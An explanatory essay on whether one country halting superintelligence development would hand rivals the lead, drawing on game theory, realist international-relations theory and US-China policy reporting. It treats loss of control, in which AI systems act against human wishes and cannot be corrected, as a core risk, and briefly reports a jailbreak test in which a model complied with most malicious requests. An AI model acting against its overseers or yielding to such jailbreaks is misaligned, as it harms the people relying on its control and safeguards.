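# Would unilateral restraint on superintelligence hand the advantage to rivals?

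## What a taboo on superintelligence would ask, and why some fear obeying it alone

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. It is a step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as AI that matches or beats the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They suggest superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

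Many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Some opponents hope for a superintelligence taboo, a shared norm that no responsible state or company builds it. People disagree about whether a country could safely honour such a norm while a rival ignored it, and the answer depends partly on what kind of thing a taboo is.

### Taboos and treaties

Unlike a treaty, which governments negotiate and which binds those that join, a taboo can exist without a written text. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, based on the belief that such use is wrong and not just on the fact that nobody has done it since 1945. The taboo draws a bright line because a single use would put everyone in a new world with unimaginable consequences. It is separate from the Nuclear Nonproliferation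 Treaty of 1968, which governs who may possess the weapons and lets five states keep them pending disarmament.

A taboo on superintelligence would require a state to give up the capability itself, whereas a state that honours the nuclear taboo keeps its arsenal and can still retaliate if another state breaks the rule. The nuclear case is good evidence that a norm can grow without a treaty (and, on Tannenwald's account, partly against the wishes of the United States), but it is much weaker evidence that a country could safely honour a ban on building something while its rival built it.

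Crossing the line would also be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because a developer might move gradually from very capable AI to superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes drawing the line early, at systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI would enforce it. Powerful tools without that combination, for instance in medicine or science, would remain legal. Inspectors can measure computation more easily than intelligence, but a fixed cap would permit more capable systems as algorithms improved.

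### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released the best-known appeal for such a prohibition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 70,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a parallel petition.

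The organisers sought and obtained signatures from across politics. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names two Chinese signatories: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. They signed as individuals, and their signatures do not commit the Chinese government. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents in a US poll, which the institute released alongside the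 Statement, said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Neither condition concerns what other countries do, and the drafters did not specify who would impose the prohibition. A worldwide rule would restrain everyone, but a demand on one government would be a call for unilateral restraint, meaning stopping or slowing without a matching commitment from the rival.

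### The objection

A norm binds only those who honour it, so if one state stops and its rival carries on, the state that stopped has no superintelligence and little say over how the rival builds or uses one. The cautious state would be at its rival's mercy if superintelligence brought military dominance, and it would still suffer the consequences if the rival lost control of its system. A government that expects this has reason to keep going, even if it would have preferred that nobody build superintelligence. Critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cast China as the rival.

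*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against a race, shows how fear of a rival can lead even a government that takes the dangers seriously to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that building it will end in loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct them. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers the Chinese military dominance that would follow at least as bad as loss of control. Restraint then carries twice the risk of a worst-case outcome, so a government that puts its own survival first will build superintelligence.

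The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two disasters are equally bad. Suppose a Chinese project carried the same 10% risk of loss of control, and the US government thought Chinese dominance only 40% as bad as loss of control. The expected harm from restraint would be 0.20 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 0.09, compared with 0.10 from building. Counting harms alone, restraint would be slightly better.

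### Two games

That example treats China's behaviour as a fixed probability, but China's leaders face the same choice and are watching the United States. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other in this way. In the simplest model, two states each choose to restrain themselves or to race, so both restrain, both race, or either one races while the other restrains. Game theorists call the result for a state that restrains alone the sucker's payoff.

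One of the four outcomes is easy to overlook. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The memorandum covered Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither would build, which Jervis notes strongly biased the analysis. The objection to a superintelligence taboo similarly leaves out the possibility that both sides stop whenever it compares racing only with stopping alone.

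The result depends on how the states rank the four outcomes. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. Higher numbers are better, and the sucker's payoff is in bold.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state likes racing alone best:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | **0**, 4 |
| A races | 4, **0** | 1, 1 |

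If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. A promise to restrain does not help if the game is played once, because each state would gain by breaking it.

In a trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt or assurance game, each state likes mutual restraint best:

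| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | **0**, 3 |
| A races | 3, **0** | 1, 1 |

If B races, A should still race, scoring 1 instead of 0. But if B restrains, A now does better to restrain too, scoring 4 instead of 3. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both restrain and one where both race. These are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can gain by changing course alone. The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who need everyone's help to catch a stag, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

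The two games differ only in whether a state's best outcome is racing alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or nobody racing, as in the trust dilemma. Theorists of relative gains hold that states care about doing better than their rivals, which is one reason to expect the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue for the trust dilemma, saying that even a state racing alone risks provoking a war, losing control of its own system, or concentrating so much power at home that its democracy does not survive.

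A state in a trust dilemma also has to judge the probability, *p*, that its rival will restrain itself. With the numbers above, restraint has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and racing has one of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's illustration gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so neither threshold is an estimate of how much trust the United States and China would need. The comparison supports Katzke and Futerman's general point that the worse a mutual race is relative to mutual restraint, the less certain each side has to be about the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing beats restraint by exactly 1 at every value of *p*.

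The objection still applies if the situation is a trust dilemma, because the worst outcome for a state is still to hold back while its rival races. Jervis gives several reasons why a state might fear this outcome even when both sides want the same thing. The other side may misunderstand the situation or give in to temptation. Its leaders may change their minds, or new leaders may replace them. Voicing the suspicion can make matters worse, because a state that learns its rival distrusts it has more reason to expect the rival to race.

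How bad it is to restrain alone can also vary. Jervis points out that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before choosing. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides in effect disagreed about the size of the number in bold. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

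### Four policies

Governments have more options than racing or stopping for good. Positions in the debate over superintelligence fall roughly into four policies, which differ in how they respond to a rival.

| Policy | If the rival restrains | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Race | Race |
| Pacing within the lead | Slow down, but stay ahead | Slow down, but stay ahead |
| Conditional restraint | Keep restraining | Resume racing |
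| Unconditional unilateral restraint | Stop | Stop |

Someone who sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, or as a trust dilemma with a rival they don't trust, would naturally favor a policy of no restraint.

Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed without halting it. It does not fit neatly into a two-by-two table because it depends on the lead, meaning how far one side's AI is ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. A country that is behind cannot follow this policy, but one that is twelve months ahead could spend six of those months on safety work and still reach superintelligence first, if it has judged the lead correctly and the rival does not steal its work in the meantime.

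Conditional restraint suits a trust dilemma. The two sides can agree to it jointly, or one can stop first for a while and wait for the other to respond. Katzke and Futerman note that, in theory, a credible promise to restrain if the other side does would be enough to persuade the other side to join. But they doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They put more weight on verification, which would let each side see whether the other had started to race.

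Restraint by one country, whatever its rival does, serves that country's own interest only if joining a race is also worse for it than letting the rival race alone. That could be true if a second racer mainly added to the danger of losing control. The policy can also be defended on grounds other than national interest. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the earth's atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

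A state can combine these policies, and it can do a good deal alone without stopping. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, urge the United States to work to improve AI safety both alone and with other states.

### States and companies

People make the same argument about companies. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told O'Brien that the heads of AI companies were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and felt irresistible pressure not to let a competitor overtake them. Some evidence supports this. In March 2023 the institute published a letter asking AI developers to pause training more powerful models, and none of the major companies did. Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding a competing AI company at the time.

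The stakes differ for companies and countries, however. Aguirre describes the prize for companies as a large share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual economic output, and the prize for countries as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons. A company that stops alone may lose customers and investors, but its country need not fall behind if the company has domestic competitors. When a government stops all the companies under its jurisdiction, the whole country bears the loss.

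A government can also bind every developer in its country with one law, so that no company has to restrain itself while its domestic competitors race. Tegmark hopes to stigmatise the race enough that the US government does this. Such a law would leave foreign developers free to continue, so states would then face the same dilemma as companies. Jervis observes that no authority can make and enforce rules for states, and that policies that would benefit everyone if others cooperated "may bring disaster if they do not".

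## Relative gains and the sucker's payoff in realist theory

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Realism starts from anarchy and expects rivalry to follow. The objection to a superintelligence taboo draws on two realist worries. One is the sucker's payoff, which is what a state gets when it keeps a deal and its rival cheats. The other is relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival, as opposed to absolute gains, meaning what it gains whatever others get. Either worry can arise without the other. A government might fear that its rival will cheat on a deal that benefits both equally, and it might also turn down a deal that nobody would break because its rival would get more from it.

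### Why states ask who gains more

Kenneth Waltz set out the standard account of relative gains in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumes that states want at least to survive and that each has to provide for its own safety. When a deal would profit two insecure states, Waltz argues, each has to ask "Who will gain more?", while a firm in a country with working courts need only ask whether a contract would leave it better off. If the deal splits the gains two to one, the state with the bigger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. So the two will not cooperate, even for large mutual gains, while each fears what the other would do with its new strength.

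Two governments can worry about relative gains even if neither is hostile, because neither knows what the other will want in ten years. In teaching material that applies the idea to China and the United States, the Open University notes that either country might sacrifice economic growth out of concern for its relative position. Either might also give up gains from trade because it worried about the security balance.

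Waltz also expects states to copy the military innovations of the most capable state, since those that don't will fall behind. A government that accepted this would expect the United States and China each to follow any move the other made towards superintelligence.

In Waltz's theory, though, relative position is a means to survival. States can safely pursue profit, tranquillity or power only once they have secured their survival. This ranking matters for superintelligence because building it might threaten the survival of the state that builds it.

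### The fear of being exploited

Waltz explains why a state might reject a bargain that both sides would keep. Jervis is more concerned with states that want to cooperate but are afraid to. Many steps that make one state safer make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy that strong could also threaten German trade and colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, pointed out that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Grey was right, but the British often overlooked how exposed Germany was at sea.

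Jervis holds that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of this dilemma. Even a hunter who prefers venison and trusts the others will probably leave the stag hunt for a rabbit if a day without food means starving. So trust may not be enough when the sucker's payoff is death. States can usually survive greater losses than such a hunter. When a friend feared that war would ruin England, Adam Smith replied that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". Jervis thinks this resilience is one of the main reasons international life is not worse.

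Some states can safely wait longer than others before responding to a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent because, as an island, it could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by that point, so it insisted on a right to intervene early in other countries' affairs. Much of the disagreement about a superintelligence taboo has the same form. People who think the United States could see a Chinese project coming and still respond reason like the British, while people who think it would then be too late reason like the Austrians.

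Jervis argues that the worst result of being exploited is loss of sovereignty, and that this loss matters more when the two states have very different values and ideologies. For this reason, many Americans would mind a Chinese lead in AI much more than an equally large British one.

### Grieco's formula

By the 1980s, neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane had accepted that anarchy makes cooperation hard. They argued that states could still cooperate because repeated dealings give each side a reason to keep its word and international institutions make cheating easier to spot. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood the realist argument. They had addressed the fear of cheating but assumed that each state looks only at its own payoff. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they try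 above all to stop others from improving their relative capabilities.

Grieco wrote the idea as a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's payoff, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. (This W is not the winner's advantage, which measures how much better it is to win a race safely than to see the rival win it safely.) If k is 0, U equals V and the state cares only about absolute gains, as the institutionalists assumed. If k is 1, the state values a one-point advantage over its rival as much as one more point for itself.

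The formula can change which game two states are playing. In the trust dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint gives each state 4, a mutual race gives each 1, racing alone gives 3, and restraining alone gives 0. The formula leaves the first two payoffs unchanged because there is no gap between the states. Racing alone is now worth 3 − *k*(0 − 3), or 3 + 3*k*, and restraining alone is worth 0 − *k*(3 − 0), or −3*k*.

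Racing alone therefore beats mutual restraint when 3 + 3*k* is greater than 4, that is, when *k* exceeds one third. Racing is already the better reply to a rival that races, because 1 is more than −3*k*. Above that threshold, then, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

A smaller *k* also makes restraint harder. Restraint is now the better choice only if the probability *p* that the rival restrains itself is above (1 + 3*k*)/2.

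| Sensitivity *k* | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual race | Restraining alone | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | above 50% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 4 | 1 | −0.3 | above 65% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 1 | −0.6 | above 80% |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 | a tie even at 100% |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −3 | no level is enough |

Two governments can agree that a world without superintelligence would be better for both of them and still race if each cares enough about coming out ahead. The kind of remedy that could work changes between the first row and the last, even though the technology and its dangers stay the same. In the upper rows, inspections that reassured each side about the other could be enough to produce restraint. In the last row, a government would want to race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so an agreement would also need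 penalties or some other way to remove the advantage of breaking it.

The one-third threshold depends on these made-up payoffs, however. In general, *k* must exceed the payoff from mutual restraint minus the payoff from racing alone, divided by the lead over its rival that a state gains by racing alone. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone is worth 2, and the lead is 2, so *k* would have to exceed 8/2, or 4. A state would have to value a one-point advantage over its rival more than four points of its own payoff. That is an extreme preference, so someone who accepts Katzke and Futerman's view of the dangers can grant that states care about relative gains and still expect a trust dilemma.

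The formula also captures Grieco's separate worry about deals that both sides keep. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to the United States and 5 to China, perhaps because the United States gives up a lead. Its value to the United States then falls to 4 − *k*, and racing alone becomes more attractive once *k* exceeds one quarter. China, which trails and gains more from the deal, would keep to it at much higher values of *k*. If these numbers are roughly right, the leading state would be harder to persuade.

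Grieco argued that *k* varies but is always above zero, even between allies. He argued that it is higher when the other state is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security rather than prosperity, when a state's relative power is declining, and when a state can easily convert its payoff into capabilities or carry its influence over to other issues.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that the formula is more permissive than Grieco's description of it. Grieco writes that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or sharply limit its part in it, if it expects its partners to gain more. But if a deal gives one state 25 units and its partner 60, and *k* is 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. Because that is above zero, it accepts, even though its partner gets more than twice as much. Lieshout counts this as a defect in the equation. It seems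 more useful to read it as a correction to Grieco's description, since states do sign plenty of lopsided agreements.

### Snidal, Powell and the limits of the argument

Duncan Snidal, a political scientist who modelled the problem in 1991, accepted that a concern with relative gains blocks cooperation between two states and gives a good reason to treat anarchy between them as a prisoner's dilemma. But he found that the effect weakens quickly as the number of states grows. Suppose a deal gives one state 2 and its partner 3. If they are the only two states, the first falls behind by 1. If there are eight other states that gain nothing, the first also pulls ahead of each of them by 2. Refusing the deal would keep it from falling behind its partner, but it would also give up its lead over the other eight.

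Snidal also found that concern about relative gains matters much less if the states were not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. It still matters in the worked example above, but only because mutual restraint in the original game was worth just one point more than racing alone.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why states worry about relative gains. The usual explanation was that realists and institutionalists attribute different preferences to states. In Powell's model, states care only about their own absolute gains, but their circumstances vary, in particular whether a state that gains more today can use force against the other tomorrow. If the losses from fighting are low enough to make it worthwhile, a gap in today's gains threatens tomorrow's, and cooperation breaks down. If the losses are too high, the gap is harmless and the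 same two states can cooperate.

Grieco's formula makes *k* look like a trait of the state, close to envy. On Powell's account, a high *k* is a sign that a rival could use its lead against the state, so anything that prevents this, such as better defences or a secure ability to retaliate, should lower *k*.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco stood by his position. He called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He was harsher about Snidal, arguing that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of confronting it. For superintelligence, Powell's point seems the most important of the three, because the objection to unilateral restraint depends heavily on the claim that a lead could become military dominance.

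Some scholars doubt that the distinction between absolute and relative gains is worth keeping. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, argues that dividing a good is always relative. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. China kept what it had, and India signed despite getting less than it wanted. Any goodwill that followed was an added benefit and did not change the division. A freeze on AI development would raise a similar issue, because it would fix the two countries' positions on the day it began, and each government could complain about the date.

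### When the sucker's payoff matters less

Jervis had already given a more practical list of conditions. Cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from mutual cooperation, lose more from mutual defection, gain less from exploiting others, or lose less when others exploit them. A government can deliberately change some of these payoffs, including some of its rival's. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American defence analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters. If its missiles could survive an attack, the Soviet Union would have less reason to fear one, though the United States would lose some of its power to coerce the Soviets.

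Splitting one large transaction into a series of small ones also helps, because each side can check at every step whether the other has cooperated and loses little if the other has not. Jervis thinks conflicts between satisfied powers would be much more common if international politics were not mostly a series of small transactions.

Military technology matters too. Jervis asks whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether a state can tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The possible answers combine to give four situations.

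| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive weapons** | The most dangerous case, since arming for safety looks like arming for attack and waiting is risky | A security dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe at once |
| **States can tell them apart** | States can show that they mean no harm, but aggression is still tempting | The most stable case |

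Leaders' beliefs about a technology can matter as much as the technology itself. Bismarck's wars had been short, cheap and decisive, and before 1914 most European decision makers expected the next war to be the same. They therefore kept large armies, lined up allies in advance and felt strong pressure to strike first. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis remarks that if the combatants had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. Today's governments are even less able to judge superintelligence, because nobody has built it, and they could race to build it in the mistaken belief that it would be a decisive weapon.

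*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) reaches a less hopeful result without relying on mistakes of this kind. In the security dilemma, states content with the status quo arm because they are unsure whether others are content too. In Fearon's model, states arm wastefully even without that uncertainty. Arming to deter an attack is expensive, which makes peace worth less to the state that pays for it. That state becomes more dangerous to its neighbour, so the neighbour has to arm more as well. States can agree to limit their arms, but only to the point where deeper cuts would make one of them prefer war. If the model carries over to AI, two rivals might manage to cap the most dangerous systems while each kept enough AI for its own defence, but agreeing to give up military AI altogether would be harder.

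### Where superintelligence fits

Most of these conditions favour the objection. The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in AI, so the situation is close to the two-player case where Snidal thought the concern with relative gains was strongest. They are long-standing rivals, the issue is security, and AI is useful in almost every field, so *k* should be high by each of Grieco's tests that involve the relationship or the payoff. If superintelligence could be a decisive weapon, Powell's condition also holds in an unusually strong form, because the lead itself might allow a state to use force with few losses.

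Jervis's conditions are not much more comforting. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into other people's computers, and an inspector who measures a data centre's computing power cannot tell which use the owner intends. This puts superintelligence in the upper row of the table above. Whether it belongs in the left or right column depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which the theory does not determine.

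Repetition, the usual remedy, may also fail. Jervis notes that racing stops being the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma if states play it indefinitely, because each side can then punish the other for defecting. If the first superintelligence let its owner dominate everyone else, there would be no later round in which to punish defection. Small steps, such as limits that the two sides tighten every few months, would restore some repetition, provided neither side could get from a permitted system to a decisive one between inspections.

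Having only two leading players is less clearly bad than Snidal's result suggests. Lieshout points out that in a small group it is easier to notice when someone fails to do their part, and two governments can watch each other much more closely than twenty can. More players would not necessarily help, either. Snidal's result depends on gains that accumulate gradually, so that being slightly behind one state matters less to a state that is ahead of many others. If any one racer could win everything, each additional racer would be one more that might cheat.

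The main counterargument comes from Waltz's own ranking of aims. States worry about relative gains because they want to survive, so a realist has no reason to recommend a relative gain that puts survival at risk. In Lieshout's example, a state may hate that its ally will gain far more than it does, but it will still join the alliance if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Losing control of a superintelligence could be a similar shared threat, because it would harm both the developer and its rival.

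Shared harm also weakens the effect of *k* in Grieco's formula. If a disaster leaves both states equally badly off, there is no gap for *k* to multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that racing alone carries a 10% chance of loss of control, which would leave both states at −10. The racer's expected payoff falls from 3 to 1.7, its rival's falls from 0 to −1, and the gap between them shrinks from 3 to 2.7. Racing alone then beats mutual restraint only if *k* is above about 0.85, compared with one third without that risk. At a 30% chance of loss of control, the threshold is about 2.3.

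The danger only turns the situation back into a trust dilemma, so it is a strong argument for mutual restraint and a much weaker one for stopping alone. A state that holds back while its rival races still bears the 10% risk, and it is behind if nothing goes wrong. With *k* at 0.5, its position is worth −1 − 0.5 × 2.7, or −2.35. If it joined the race and the overall risk stayed at 10%, its expected payoff would be about −0.1. It would therefore still do better to race if its rival did, unless its entry pushed the risk of loss of control above roughly 30%.

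If a two-sided race were that much more dangerous, the states would be playing Chicken, the game named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A mutual race would be the worst outcome, worse even than the sucker's payoff, so a state that was sure its rival would race should hold back. But Jervis warns that the advantage in Chicken goes to the side that can convince the other it will never give way. If a government announced how much it feared a two-sided race, its rival might speed up because it expected that government to stop.

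### How far the theory goes

Realist theory makes the objection to unilateral restraint a reasonable one, because it shows that a government could want a world without superintelligence, have no aggressive aims and still be right to refuse to stop alone. It does not show that governments should refuse a stop that binds both sides and that each can verify. To conclude that, a realist must also claim that relative position matters enough to outweigh the shared danger, and no one has measured that weight (*k*) for the United States or China.

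Waltz meant his theory to explain the pressures that the international system puts on states, not as a guide to what a particular government will or should do. A state can resist the pressure to compete, but Waltz expects it to suffer if other states compete.

A government also can't tell from the theory what kind of rival it faces, and governments have misjudged rivals in both directions. Jervis describes how Britain treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. The resulting policy might have worked well with a satisfied Germany, but it helped to destroy Europe. He also suggests that France may have suffered from the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when its demand for a high level of security made it hard to build on any common interest with Germany. These examples show what each mistake looks like, but an American government would need evidence about China to judge which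 one it is closer to making.

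## The case that restraint by democracies hands the lead to China

Most American officials who oppose a slowdown have already decided which of those two mistakes they fear more. They expect China to exploit any pause, and they doubt that the United States could recover. Written out in full, their argument runs as follows:

1. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals.
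2. China is close behind the United States and wants to lead.
3. A norm against building superintelligence would bind open societies more tightly than closed ones.
4. An authoritarian winner could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.
5. Therefore a democracy that stopped alone would end up worse off than one that raced.

Few people who hold this view spell out every step, and they tend to leave out the premise that a taboo on superintelligence would bind China less tightly than the United States. The argument needs this premise because if the taboo bound both countries equally, neither would be restraining itself alone.

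### Why second place might be permanent

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the fullest version of the argument. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of only months could be enough if AI began to improve very quickly.

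In 2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American labs. He expected China to catch up once its leaders took AGI seriously, by building data centres and power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. By April 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, put the American lead at only three to six months (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). The AI company Anthropic gave a similar figure, "at least several months", in *2028* (2026), its paper on competition with China. Anthropic's head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies (Chhabra, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

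A pause looks more dangerous when the lead is short, because a shorter pause would be enough to erase it. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman, argued in remarks on the website of the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) that even a six-day lead would matter, since the country with the better model could use that time to find and fix holes in its own software.

In its paper, however, Anthropic describes competition with China as a continuing struggle for advantage and warns that the word "race" suggests one side will win conclusively. The fear that a few lost months could never be recovered assumes a single decisive moment. Someone who accepts Anthropic's view could still want democracies to lead, but would have a weaker case against a brief pause, because a country that fell behind could catch up again.

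Those who fear permanent authoritarian rule point out that dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this dependence. Aschenbrenner describes robotic soldiers and police that obey one leader perfectly, and lie detectors that find dissenters. He concludes that such a ruler would face almost none of the threats that ended past dictatorships. The Soviet Union eventually collapsed, but on this account democracies could not count on a China with superintelligence doing the same.

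An American president could use the same machinery. The argument therefore assumes that courts, elections and a free press would still limit a democratic winner. President Donald Trump undercut that assumption in September 2026 when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports. If a president's character is the only check, the two possible winners differ much less than the argument assumes.

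### Why a norm might bind only one side

A taboo has no inspectors or judges, so it depends on people to expose and punish those who break it. In a democracy, many people can do this without the government's approval. Employees can go to a newspaper, which can publish the story. Injured parties can sue, shareholders can sell their shares, and voters can remove a government that tolerated a superintelligence project. Any of them can cause trouble for a developer even if the government wants the project to continue.

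Some of this was already happening in the United States in 2026, even without a taboo. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused technology companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still employed at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at up to 10%. Their warnings set off a national argument about whether AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent responded that the government would not give the companies a "liability shield", which leaves them open to lawsuits.

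Local politics can also slow construction. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, after years of offering tax breaks to attract them. Pennsylvania's governor ordered developers seeking state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and environmental protection. These opponents mostly cared about electricity bills, water and noise. If building superintelligence also became shameful, they would have one more reason to object, and companies would probably find it harder to hire staff and get permits.

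A one-party state faces few of these pressures. It can censor reports of a secret project, keep the matter out of court and punish employees who talk. A Chinese developer has to satisfy the Party leadership, so foreign disapproval would matter only as much as the leadership cared about it.

Anthropic offers some evidence that safety concerns have less effect in China. It says in a paper that growing numbers of Chinese researchers worry about AI risks, but that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these labs, and the figures concern ordinary safety practice, so they are weak evidence about whether China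 would honour a ban on superintelligence. But they suggest that Chinese researchers' worries do not easily change how their companies act.

This difference in openness would matter even if both governments publicly endorsed the taboo. An American government that cheated would have to hide a very large project from reporters, congressional committees and its own staff, which a Chinese government could do more easily. The strongest precedent for people who distrust such norms is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

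One problem with this premise is that free institutions do not all push towards restraint. Shareholders are supposed to help enforce the norm, but ABC News reports that technology stocks slipped in September 2026 when investors thought companies might build fewer data centres. Voters are divided too, and some are torn themselves. Amy Kremer, a Republican critic of the data-centre boom, wanted guardrails that protected children and workers "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

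So far these institutions have not stopped anyone from pursuing superintelligence. A majority in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported waiting, but the American government rejected a slowdown. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option. This is a problem for the objection, because a norm could hand the lead to China only if it were strong enough to stop American companies, and to do that it would have to overcome the fear of China that the objection expresses. The premise is best read as a prediction about what would happen once a taboo had taken hold, and no such taboo exists today.

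The other problem is that a closed state may have its own reasons to hold back. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that Beijing worries AI could weaken the Party's tight control over information, and that China's spy chief has warned of AI-driven "cognitive" warfare against the government. Bessent said Chinese officials came to see how powerful the technology was partly because a Chinese model called Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. China's leaders could also order a stop without first winning a vote or a lawsuit.

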